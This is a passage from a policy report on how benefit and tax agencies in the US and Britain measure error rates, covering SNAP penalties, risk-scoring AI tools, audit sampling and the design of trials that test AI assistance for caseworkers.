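A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year and has a 12% error rate would owe $300 million under the new law. Under the older penalty, which was still in the regulations in July 2026, it would owe 10% of the errors above 6% of benefits, or $12 million, and only if USDA was 95% confident that the state had been well above the national rate for two years in a row.

The new charge also does not account for sampling error. If the standard error is one percentage point and the state's true rate is 5.5%, the state has about a 31% chance of a measured rate of 6% or more, which would cost it $100 million. A state with a true rate of 6.5% has the same chance of avoiding the charge.

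When a state's error rate is near a boundary, a couple of cases can decide which side it falls on. If a state reviews 1,020 households with an average benefit of $300, its sample covers $306,000 in payments. At a measured rate of 10.1%, clearing two errors of $160 each would bring the rate just under 10%, before any federal correction, and save the state $100 million. In 2012, a reviewer had much less reason to ask about one more prescription that might clear an error.

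Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, defends the law and points out that the debate about state budgets has neglected the low-income households that improper payments affect most. This is partly right, because underpaid families miss out on money they are due and states pursue overpaid ones for repayment. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that Congress should repeal the cost shift, and that a programme can be accurate on paper and still fail to reach people who need it. They can both be right, since they disagree partly about which errors states will remove first, which depends on how states use the tools they are now buying.

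### What states are buying AI to do

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, uses AI and fixed rules to look for likely errors before a caseworker approves a SNAP claim. Blake reports that it made 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, which a state official called "a massive improvement". That is less than $9 per review. If those households were due $300 each on average, the errors it found would be about 3% of their benefits, far less than a state with a 10% error rate should expect. The tool may be missing most errors, or the cases it reviewed may have had unusually few. Michigan hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

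Nevada spent about $1 million on SAS software that scores its whole SNAP caseload by risk so staff can look at the riskiest cases first. SAS says the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature has set aside $4 million for machine learning. Stratman reports in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that New York City staff use a tool that spots mismatched calculations before anyone processes the case. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports advocates' concern that there is little evidence of safeguards.

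The tools may well improve decisions. If software detects that a caseworker typed a weekly wage into a monthly box, the caseworker can fix it in a minute without contacting the household. Other flags can't be settled from the file. If software detects that someone's hours vary, the caseworker has to ask for more payslips, a letter from the employer or proof of rent, and some people who qualify won't manage to send them in time.

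The payment error rate improves when those people drop out. Suppose 1,000 households receive $300 each, with $30,000 of errors among them, a rate of 10%. Software flags 200 households with irregular wages, whose errors average $120. The state asks all 200 for more documents, and 60 fail to supply them and lose their benefits. Errors fall by $7,200 and payments by $18,000, so the rate is now $22,800 out of $282,000, or 8.1%. The state has moved from the 15% charge to the 10% one without correcting any payments. If 50 of those 60 households were entitled to some benefits, the payment error rate doesn't count their loss. The other rate may not either, since reviewers would probably find that the state had asked for the documents properly.

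No state has published figures showing whether this is happening. Nevada says its software hasn't led to any wrongful denials or delayed benefits, but the only way to know is to reinvestigate a random sample of the refusals that followed a flag. Michigan has reason to do so because an earlier automated system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. When the state reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings, 93% were wrong. Unlike MiDAS, MiCARA leaves each decision to a caseworker.

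ProPublica reports that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of the state's participants, lost SNAP benefits in the months after the new law. This doesn't prove that they were wrongly denied, because the law also tightened eligibility and the state agency was short of money, so some no longer qualified and others may have given up on the paperwork. But the next largest fall, in Florida, was under 16%. Arizona's payment error rate doesn't measure how many of the 400,000 were still entitled to help.

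A state could publish three numbers for both flagged and unflagged cases: how often the decision to flag or not was right, how many households then lost benefits, and how many of those households were found eligible on reinvestigation.

### Unemployment insurance counts wrongful denials

The US Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme gives refusals more weight than SNAP does. Most states reinvestigate about 480 paid claims a year and about 150 refusals of each of three kinds: those based on wages, on how the job ended, and on other matters, such as whether the person was available for work. Investigators look into the reason for each refusal and report how often the person should have been paid. The programme's statistics can therefore count the care assistant who quit as wrongly refused, whereas SNAP's can't do the same for a family whose payslip went missing.

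The estimates are imprecise. With margins of error of five or six percentage points on each kind of refusal, a state would need several years of data to notice a modest change after it introduced an AI tool. Federal staff check some of the cases and the state's methods, but they do not correct the state's figure with a regression, as SNAP does. Investigators' mistakes therefore remain in the published rate.

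The quarterly quality review mostly measures procedure and reasoning, so a decision with the right outcome can fail because nobody contacted the employer. Reviewers use the case files to score a random sample of written decisions. In a large state, the sample is typically 50 decisions about how a job ended and 50 about other issues. A decision needs at least 95 points out of 100 to pass. With 50 cases and a pass rate near the 75% target, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so one quarter's result is nearly useless for judging a new tool. Combining four quarters reduces the margin to six points.

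An agency that gives adjudicators an AI tool for drafting questions should expect to see the effect first in the quality review, because better questions produce more complete case files. Only the reinvestigations can show whether more complete files lead to fewer wrongful denials.

### Social Security checks approvals more than refusals

State agencies make the first decision on most US disability claims, and federal staff review random samples of both approvals and refusals from every state. Under the main measure, net accuracy, a case is wrong if the review changes the decision or if the state agency doesn't supply missing evidence in time. The target is 97%. Reviewers read the medical file and don't examine the claimant, so the measure gives little information about evidence that nobody requested.

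Federal law also requires Social Security to review at least half of the states' disability insurance approvals before payments begin, but no equivalent rule covers refusals. A statistical model selects the approvals most likely to be wrong, which is a sensible way to find errors but not to estimate how common they are. As a result of the rule, an examiner who approves a borderline claim is much more likely to have it sent back than one who refuses it. This resembles the pressure that SNAP states now face.

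Judges approve roughly half of the disability claimants whose appeals reach them. As in asylum cases, an error rate can't be calculated from appeals, and a claimant's health may have worsened by the hearing. But the approval rate is hard to reconcile with 97% accuracy unless a large share of the mistakes involve evidence missing from the file.

### Britain's "official error"

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, publishes an annual estimate of fraud and error. Its reviewers draw random samples of claims in payment, go through each one with the claimant and compare what the person received with what was due. For benefits it doesn't sample that year, the department uses an older estimate.

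Unlike SNAP's payment error rate, the British estimate separates errors by cause. Fraud covers people who gave wrong information dishonestly, and claimant error covers those who did so by accident. Official error means staff delayed, failed to act or got the assessment wrong, and nobody outside government materially contributed to the mistake. For the year to March 2025, the department put overpayments at about 3.3% of benefit spending, or £9.5 billion, and official error accounted for roughly a tenth of that. It reports underpayments separately, so readers can distinguish losses to claimants from losses to the government.

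Official error is the useful category for assessing an AI tool because it isolates the mistakes that better casework could prevent, but classifying errors takes judgement. If a caseworker asks a confusing question and the claimant answers it wrongly, the reviewer may well record a claimant error, even though a better question would have prevented it. An AI tool that drafts clearer questions could therefore reduce claimant error without changing official error.

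The national figure is also too imprecise to show the effect of one tool. If official-error overpayments are about 0.4% of spending and a tool removes a fifth of them, the rate falls by about 0.08 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in an annual sample. The samples include only claims in payment, so people whom the department wrongly refused altogether don't appear in any of the three categories.

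## How tax agencies measure the quality of their decisions

Tax agencies need to separate their own mistakes from the public's even more than benefit agencies do, because taxpayers calculate their own tax and the agency checks only a small share of returns. If a shopkeeper leaves out some income, that is the taxpayer's mistake, but the agency makes its own if the examiner who audits the return misses that income or disallows a deduction the shopkeeper was entitled to. Agencies have put far more work into measuring taxpayers' mistakes than their own.

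### Random audits and the tax gap

The main measure of taxpayers' mistakes is the tax gap. *Measuring tax gaps 2026 edition* (2026), from the British tax authority HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), defines it as the difference between the tax that people should in theory pay and what they do pay. Neither HMRC nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can see unreported income in its own records, so both audit some returns at random.

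The IRS measures the quality of its decisions through its National Research Program. It divides taxpayers into groups by income and by the tax credits they claim, draws returns at random from each group, and weights the results to represent all taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sample has been about 15,000 returns a year but has been shrinking. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only the items that looked suspicious. HMRC's equivalent in Britain is the random enquiry programme. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) lists self-assessed income tax and employers' payroll taxes among the parts of its tax gap estimate that use the programme.

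The IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022 and that it will never collect $606 billion of this. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson, who used to run research at the IRS, explains that the projection relies partly on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted to reflect 2022 filing patterns. Johnson warns that without the update due in autumn 2025, it will be harder to judge how recent staff cuts and tax changes have affected compliance. The 2022 figure was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

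HMRC publishes tax gap estimates every year, but the first ones can change a lot. Tax Justice UK's *Tax Gap 2026* (2026), a campaign group's press release, puts the gap for 2024-25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of the tax due, which is £6.4 billion more than the year before. But HMRC had just raised its estimate for that earlier year by £6.4 billion, so the revision was as large as the year-on-year change.

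### What the examiners miss

Examiners miss some unpaid tax even in random audits. To estimate how much, the IRS uses a technique called detection controlled estimation, which relies on differences between examiners. If one group of examiners finds an average of $1,000 in unpaid tax per return and another finds $500 on similar random returns, the second group is probably missing at least half of the unpaid tax. A statistical model makes this comparison across many examiners, adjusts for differences between the returns they audited, and estimates what they would all have found if they had been as good as the best examiners.

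GAO reports that the adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals under-reported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS therefore believes that its examiners found only about 52% of under-reported tax, even in its most thorough audits. This is the closest thing to a published accuracy figure for American tax examiners, but it has serious limits. It covers only missed tax, so if an examiner wrongly disallows a deduction, the IRS counts the amount in its statistics as the taxpayer's error. The IRS also reports no standard errors for its projections, because they combine several methods.

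GAO found that the IRS had never analysed why examiners miss so much. Missing records, poor training and well-hidden income would each need a different remedy, and an AI tool might help with only one of them. The IRS agreed to look into the causes and said in July 2025 that it was developing a new method with an outside group, for a tax gap report due in summer 2026.

HMRC also multiplies its audit results to allow for missed errors. *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (HMRC, 2020) explains that the American method did not work on British data because each caseworker had handled too few of the cases. An agency that wants to measure missed errors by comparing its staff therefore has to give each of them enough randomly chosen cases.

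### Why targeted audits can't give an overall error rate

Tax agencies do most audits on returns that look wrong rather than on a random sample. This makes sense when the aim is to collect unpaid tax, but the error rate in those audits describes only the selected returns.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns. Software marks 10,000 as high-risk, and 60% of those contain errors, as do 10% of the other 90,000. The true error rate is therefore 15%. If the agency uses all of its 1,000 audits on high-risk returns, it will find errors in 60% of them. Better software may raise that figure to 70% even though the true error rate is still 15%. The agency can't correct the figure afterwards to get the true rate, because it has no information about the 90,000 returns it could not have audited.

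A tax agency that audits mostly high-risk returns can still estimate the error rate across all returns if every return has a known chance of selection. Suppose it receives 10,000 high-risk returns and 90,000 others, and audits 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. Each high-risk return had a 9% chance of selection, so each error found among them represents about 11 errors. Each of the others had a 1 in 900 chance, so each error found among them represents 900. If the agency finds 540 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, it estimates 6,000 plus 9,000 errors, or 15% of all returns. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting.

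| High-risk returns audited | Other returns audited | Errors found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 600 | none possible |
| 900 | 100 | 550 | 15%, plus or minus 5.3 points |
| 700 | 300 | 450 | 15%, plus or minus 3.1 points |
| about 100 | about 900 (all 1,000 drawn at random) | 150 | 15%, plus or minus 2.2 points |

When the agency targets more heavily, it finds more errors but estimates the overall rate less precisely. In the second row, the estimate for 90,000 returns depends on ten errors, and finding seven or thirteen instead would have moved it by 2.7 points.

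### Targeting and estimating with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS on using a single set of audits both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much goes unpaid across all returns, a problem they call "optimize-and-estimate". Their method, adaptive bin sampling, uses a model to predict how much extra tax an audit of each return would produce, based on 500 items of information from the return. It groups returns by predicted amount, gives groups with higher predictions a higher chance of selection, and picks returns at random within each group. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the agency can weight each audit result by the inverse of that chance to get an unbiased estimate, meaning one that would be right on average if the agency could repeat the exercise many times.

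The researchers tested the methods on tax returns for 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited at random. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Gap between the average estimate and the truth | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
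|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The mixed method found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the difference between it and pure targeting could be due to chance. It also audited fewer honest taxpayers than random selection did. But its estimates varied much more from run to run.

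In this table, a single estimate from pure targeting would typically have been about 19% out, compared with about 25% for the mixed method. Pure targeting needs a model to guess the results for returns that were never audited, and those guesses were off by 16% on average but varied little. Henderson and colleagues still reject it for official statistics because public agencies need unbiased estimates. Their case is stronger for a large programme, because auditing four times as many returns would roughly halve the spread of the mixed method's estimates, while the bias from a model's guesses might not shrink. That bias could also change whenever the agency updated its software, which would look like a change in taxpayers' behaviour.

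The test replayed old audits and treated the examiners' findings as the truth, so it can't measure the income they missed. The IRS was using the results in its work on choosing audits, and GAO's *Tax Gap* includes a redesigned way of picking the random sample. The same approach would suit a benefit agency whose software flags likely errors. Reviewers could spend most of their time on flagged cases and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every unflagged case had a known chance of review.

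### Checking the examiners' own decisions

The IRS judges examiners by reviewing audits after they close. Front-line managers review their own staff's work, mainly for appraisals. Separately, national reviewers score a sample of closed cases in the National Quality Review System, and the agency uses those scores to estimate the quality of a whole programme. Both groups use the same criteria. According to the IRS manual, reviewers ask whether the examiner took the right actions at the right time while protecting the taxpayer's rights. Like the quarterly review of unemployment decisions, these reviews mostly test procedure, and reviewers can't find income that left no trace in the file.

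The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS, has found weaknesses in how the IRS reviews the quality of its postal audits. TIGTA's *Actions Are Needed to Strengthen the National Quality Review System* (2013) re-examined 127 of 2,913 postal audits that national reviewers had already scored, and found errors in them. The scoring also left out some key audit requirements, so an examiner could skip one without losing marks. Accounting Today's *IRS Urged to Improve Reviews of Correspondence Audits* reports that TIGTA was also concerned that, without a way to verify how the IRS selected the sample, the scores might not represent all postal audits. The IRS had done almost 5.7 million of these audits in five years.

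These findings are 13 years old and don't show how good the reviews are now. A later TIGTA report, *Employee Plans Examination Quality Review Scores Have Declined*, covers the small unit that audits workplace pension plans. It recommended that reviewers record every reason a case failed, since managers can't correct faults that aren't recorded. According to TSCPA, a professional body for accountants, scores were low for planning the audit, developing the main issues and protecting taxpayers' rights. The unit had no measure of whether its corrections were working.

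Appeals are even harder to interpret in tax than in asylum. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, says appeals officers weigh the facts, the law and the "hazards of litigation", meaning the risk of losing in court. If an examiner bills someone $10,000 on a point where the law is unclear, an appeals officer who gives the IRS a 60% chance of winning might settle for $6,000. The right answer was probably either $10,000 or nothing, so the reduced bill doesn't show whether the examiner was wrong. A count of reduced bills would mix such compromises with real mistakes. Past appeals can still help improve future audits, and one of the IRS's AI projects analyses them for that purpose.

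### Section 1204: no marks for money collected

Congress has forbidden the IRS to judge examiners on how much tax they bring in. In Senate hearings in 1997, taxpayers complained of heavy-handed enforcement and IRS employees described pressure to produce results. Congress passed the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act the following year. Section 1204 of the act was meant to make staff decide each case on its facts rather than to meet a statistical goal.

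The section bars managers from using records of enforcement results, such as dollars assessed or property seized, to evaluate staff or suggest a target. It also requires managers to rate every employee on the fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers, and supervisors to certify every quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results in a prohibited way. Managers may still examine a single case to see whether the employee used good judgement. For example, they may ask whether an examiner was right to disallow a deduction, but not how much tax the examiner's disallowances added up to. The ban on using enforcement results removes a reward for over-charging people, which is the opposite of what case quotas did at Social Security and in the immigration courts. It also makes an examiner's rating depend more heavily on case reviews.

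TIGTA must check compliance every year. For its *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), auditors searched 3,598 staff evaluations for risky words and phrases. They found 766 instances in 441 documents, read each in context, and concluded that none broke the ban.

| Fiscal year examined | Managers used enforcement results | Fair-treatment rule not followed | Quarterly certificate missing |
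|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 12 | not checked |
| 2022 | 13 | 14 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7 | 30 | 28 |
| 2024 | 0 | 29 | 21 |

The 2024 search found no violations, but it could have missed some. It covered three units, which together employ about 3,900 of the 37,000 staff subject to the ban, and left out the division that audits small businesses and the self-employed, which has 18,602 such staff. Written evaluations also don't record what a manager says in a meeting, and the quarterly certificates depend on managers reporting their own violations.

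The 29 fair-treatment failures came from a random sample of 142 files, a rate of about 20% in those units. Most concerned missing or unsigned paperwork, which doesn't mean anyone treated a taxpayer badly. The IRS disputed some of the findings, including the late certificates, because its policy lets managers certify in a later quarter. Congress got an annual check on how managers use statistics, but it doesn't measure whether examiners' decisions are right.

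### AI help for tax staff

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and that 61% were still in development. In most of the projects aimed at fraud and non-compliance, software scores returns or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. Tools that help staff with the decision itself are newer. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the agency's manual. In November 2025 the IRS began adopting AI agents from the software company Salesforce in three offices, including the one that hears appeals (KTVU's *IRS to roll out Salesforce AI agents following workforce reduction*). According to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025), a Salesforce executive said the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money.

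IRS policy sets similar limits. TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reports that staff may not use generative AI for binding determinations or enter taxpayers' information into it. However, a trade press report, PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*, describes examiners using it to write first drafts of document requests and audit reports. A tool probably could not draft much of an audit report without taxpayers' information, so the ban may have exceptions, or the drafts may be little more than templates.

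Neither the IRS nor HMRC appears to have published a comparison of examiners' decisions with and without AI. GAO found that more than a quarter of the IRS's project entries didn't include how the project was supposed to help. The closest evidence on accuracy is about the IRS's chat service for people who owe tax. TIGTA identified 29 answers that gave too little information and 44 questions or keywords that the chatbot couldn't handle, and told the IRS to develop a way to check the service's accuracy (CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). Measurement may also get harder. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff they will complete fewer audits, leaving less data to train or update their models.

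HMRC began giving staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant in October 2025 and expected more than 50,000 of them to use it (TaxProf Blog's *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About £8 Billion Annually* (2025)). It also plans an assistant that would summarise case documents and answer caseworkers' questions, according to ICAS's *HMRC’s plans for AI*. So far HMRC has reported results in money, and Pinsent Masons' *UK firms warned following HMRC AI-powered tax crackdown* puts the revenue that AI and data analytics helped protect in 2025-26 at £10 billion. That total doesn't show how much HMRC would have recovered without the software, or how often it asked for tax that wasn't owed.

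## Designing a trial that compares error rates

To learn whether a tool changes the error rate, an agency has to compare decisions caseworkers made with it to decisions they made without it, under conditions that are otherwise as similar as possible. Careless design tends to obscure the difference between the two groups, which can make a harmful tool look harmless.

### Choosing the arms

A trial of an AI tool needs at least two groups, or "arms", one in which caseworkers decide without it and one in which they decide with its output in view. If staff already have a search tool or a template, the first group should keep it, because the trial is meant to measure what the new tool adds.

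A third arm, in which the AI decides alone, shows what caseworkers contribute. It is easy to add when the cases are closed files and nobody acts on the result. Suppose caseworkers working alone get 12% of cases wrong, the AI alone gets 9% wrong, and the two together get 11% wrong. Staff are then overriding a lot of good advice, and the agency may gain more by training them than by buying a better model.

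A historical baseline is free, but it can be misleading because rules, staff and the mix of claims change over time, and people who know they are in a trial tend to take more care. In the Colorado trial of AI-drafted questions, reviewers compared questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent on the same claims. Magesh and colleagues report that reviewers preferred the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. Comparing the tool only with old files would have credited it with an improvement that adjudicators made without it.

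### Choosing what to randomise

The simplest method is to randomise each case, with a computer deciding by chance whether the caseworker sees the AI output. Both arms then get a similar mix of easy and hard cases, and each caseworker works in both. The draw should come after staff have accepted the case into the trial, because otherwise they could steer awkward claims away from the tool. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes a Swiss trial that used this method to test software that helps officials decide where to place refugees. Officers screened cases for eligibility and then entered them into the placement tool, which randomised each one on entry. The trial took almost three and a half years to collect 1,025 cases per arm.

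Randomising by case has a weakness that grows over time, because caseworkers carry habits from one case to the next. A caseworker who uses a tool on half their claims learns to trust or ignore it more slowly than one who uses it on all of them, as in a full rollout. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) calculate how far this can distort a result in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

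In one of their models, people follow a tool more often the more they have used it. Suppose a tool is right on 85% of yes-or-no decisions, and constant use makes caseworkers 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. In 85% of the decisions this habit changes, it corrects an error, and in the other 15% it introduces one, so it raises accuracy by seven points. In a trial that shows the advice on a random half of cases, caseworkers acquire only about half the habit. The trial therefore understates the tool's benefit by about 3.5 points, more than the two-point change many agencies would want to detect. If the tool's mistakes instead teach people to ignore it, the trial overstates the benefit, but with the same figures only by about half a point, because the tool makes few mistakes.

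Randomising by caseworker avoids this problem, since each person either always or never uses the tool. However, caseworkers differ a great deal, so the trial needs many more of them. The comparison also weakens if caseworkers with the tool pass on what it finds to colleagues without it. An agency can prevent that by randomising whole offices, but then it has even fewer units to compare.

A compromise is to randomise by week, so that each caseworker alternates between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, as in the Colorado trial. Each person then serves as their own comparison. Some habits will still carry over between weeks. Excluding the first day or two of each week from the analysis would reduce this problem but not remove it.

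Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate schedule that measures the habits themselves. One group of caseworkers always has the tool, one never has it, one starts using it at staggered dates, and one begins with it and loses it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool gives its immediate effect, and comparing long-standing users with new ones shows how that effect changes with habit. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has made staff worse at deciding unaided. If a tool harms accuracy at first and helps later, staff should practise on closed cases before using it on real ones. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, staff may be trusting it too much or ignoring it, and interviews can help establish which.

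This design needs more people than most agencies could enrol. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, with a habit effect of the size above, it needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising by case did. With a habit effect twice as large, it needed about 175. For small groups, they suggest considering the simpler trial in which each person always or never has the tool. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

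Their calculations also assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial. An agency should therefore freeze the model and its instructions, because an update halfway through would make the results an average of two different tools' performance.

### Keeping the trial close to real work

Time allowances can decide the result. If caseworkers in a trial can take as long as they like, they may check every AI summary against the transcript, which they will stop doing once the queue builds up. An agency that plans to cut the allowance from 60 minutes to 45 after rollout should test that plan, ideally with three groups:

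| Group | Tool | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 60 minutes |
| B | Yes | 60 minutes |
| C | Yes | 45 minutes |

The difference in error rates between A and B measures the effect of the tool, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of the tighter allowance. If B makes fewer errors than A but C makes more than A, the tool reduces errors and the tighter allowance more than cancels that gain.

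Evaluators should count every case in the arm it was randomly assigned to, including cases where the AI failed. The asylum summary pilot returned the 9% of cases with faulty summaries to the ordinary process. As section two showed, this makes the time saving look larger, and it can also make decisions look more accurate. Suppose caseworkers without AI get 10% of cases wrong, and the AI arm has 1,000 cases, 90 of them with bad output. If caseworkers in the AI arm get 10% of the other 910 wrong and 25% of the 90, they make about 114 errors, or 11.4%. An evaluator who drops the 90 would report 10%, the same as the arm without AI.

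Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for medical trials of AI, researchers should describe any analysis of the AI's errors and how they identified them, or explain why they did no such analysis (*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). They should also report how they handled poor or missing input data. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that it was often hard to tell from published trials whether researchers had excluded bad data from the start or dealt with it later. For casework, the equivalent would be a log of every blank summary, timeout and garbled scan, with the decision that followed.

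Reviewers should score the decisions blind, as section four described, with the files from both arms mixed in a random order.

### How many cases the trial needs

An agency that wants to save time usually needs to rule out a serious increase in errors, not prove that a tool reduces them. In a non-inferiority trial, the designers set a margin, the largest rise in errors they would accept, before they see any data. They clear the tool only if the confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below the margin. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't meet this standard, because a very small trial will nearly always produce that result.

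Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use a formula that Blackwelder published in 1982. In terms of error rates it is

cases per arm = f × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − (p₂ − p₁))²

Here p₁ is the error rate without AI, p₂ is the true rate the designers expect with it, and m is the margin. The value of f depends on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the designers will tolerate. It is 6.18 if they accept a 5% chance of clearing a tool that raises the error rate by m and want an 80% chance of clearing a tool that doesn't change it.

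With an error rate of 10% in both arms and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives

6.18 × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.02² = about 2,780 cases per arm

A margin of five points needs only about 445, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. Matching the 95% confidence intervals used elsewhere in this reference raises f to 7.85 and the two figures to about 3,530 and 565.

These numbers treat every case as independent, which is reasonable if the trial randomises cases. If it randomises caseworkers, each new case from the same person adds less information, and statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

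1 + (cases per worker − 1) × within-worker correlation

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but with 50 cases per worker the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5.

| What the trial must establish (f = 6.18 for errors) | Cases per arm, randomising cases | Cases per arm, randomising caseworkers with 50 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise by less than 2 points | 2,780 | 9,600 |
| Errors rise by less than 5 points | 445 | 1,540 |
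| The tool saves time, if the true saving is 23 minutes | 48 | 165 |

The bottom row explains why pilots settle the question of time and leave accuracy open. It uses the ordinary formula for comparing two averages, and assumes that times vary between cases with a standard deviation of about 40 minutes:

2 × 7.85 × 40² / 23² = about 48 cases per arm

A saving of 23 minutes is more than half of that standard deviation, so a small trial can detect it. A decision is either right or wrong, so with a 10% error rate the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, which is 15 times a two-point rise. The number of cases needed grows with the square of that ratio. The asylum summary pilot had 95 comparison cases. On these assumptions, that was twice as many as it needed to detect the time saving and about a thirtieth of the number needed for a two-point margin on the error rate.

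Accuracy also takes much more work to measure than time does. If a reinvestigation takes six hours, 5,560 of them would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work. Few agencies will commit that much staff time to a pilot, so most will need either a wider margin or a more efficient design.

The number of cases needed also depends on how designers expect the tool to affect errors. If they have good reason to think it cuts the error rate from 10% to 8%, about 630 cases per arm will rule out a two-point rise. If they suspect it raises the rate by one point, they need about 11,600 per arm, because the trial then has to distinguish a one-point rise from a two-point rise.

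Choosing a margin means deciding how much harm to accept. If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, a margin of two percentage points means tolerating up to 2,000 more wrong decisions a year. Two points is a 20% increase in errors if the unaided error rate is 10%, but a 50% increase if it is 4%, so designers should state in advance what they will do if the unaided rate turns out lower than expected.

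With a single margin for all errors, a tool could also pass the trial while making more wrongful denials, as long as it made fewer wrongful grants. A separate margin for wrongful denials prevents this, but only claimants who qualify can be wrongly denied, so the trial needs enough of them. If 60% of claimants qualify, it needs about 4,640 claims per arm to include 2,780 from people who qualify.

A non-inferiority trial is easier to pass when it is run badly, because mistakes in running it can make the two arms look more alike. The unreliable reviewers in section four's example would hide about half of any rise in errors, so a tool that raised the true rate from 10% to 14% would appear to raise it by less than two points. Caseworkers also blur the difference if they leave the tool switched off or use ChatGPT in the no-AI arm. Evaluators should therefore test their reviewers on cases with known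 answers first, and record how often each arm actually used AI.

### Giving the same cases to both arms

Much of the difference between two groups of decisions comes from the cases themselves. Having caseworkers in both arms decide the same cases removes that source of noise. The evaluator then learns only from the cases where the two decisions differ in quality.

Imagine that 6% of cases are so confusing that caseworkers get them wrong with or without the tool. Another 4% go wrong only without it and 4% only with it, so the error rate is 10% in both arms. The calculation now depends on the 8% of cases where one decision was right and the other wrong:

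6.18 × 0.08 / 0.02² = about 1,240 cases

Caseworkers in the paired trial make about 2,470 decisions, less than half the 5,560 that the unpaired trial needed. The number of reinvestigations falls even further, from 5,560 to about 1,240, because investigators have to find the right answer only once per case. How much pairing saves depends on how often both arms get the same cases wrong, which a small pilot can estimate.

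Radiologists have long tested new imaging methods this way. In the most common design, every reader interprets every scan under both conditions. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains that this makes the best use of a given number of readers and scans. The main danger is that readers remember a scan from the first reading. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that researchers often leave at least a month between readings and randomise the order.

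The order of the two conditions matters too. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with computer marks, then read the same X-rays without them at least two weeks later. If they had learned from the first session or remembered some of the images, the unaided readings would have improved and the marks would have looked less useful. A crossover design balances the effect of order across the two conditions. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, which tested software for finding prostate cancer, 16 readers each read 30 cases, half with AI and half without it, then reread them four weeks later with the conditions swapped.

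Caseworkers may remember a benefit claim longer than a radiologist remembers a scan, because a claim is a story. It is therefore safer to give each claim to different people in the two arms than to have the same person decide it twice. In the Colorado trial, each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. Both arms then decide the same cases, and no one has to forget a claim before seeing it again. Differences between people add some noise, but switching adjudicators between arms each week reduces it.

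Radiology studies also save effort by including more rare cases than occur in practice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* had 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them cancers. An agency could do the same with claims that are easy to refuse wrongly, but it must then weight the results to match its real caseload. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of people who qualify and wrongly approve 20% of those who don't, their error rate is 15% when half the claimants qualify and 12% when 80% do. Participants shouldn't know the proportion of valid claims in the sample, since people who expect many may approve more.

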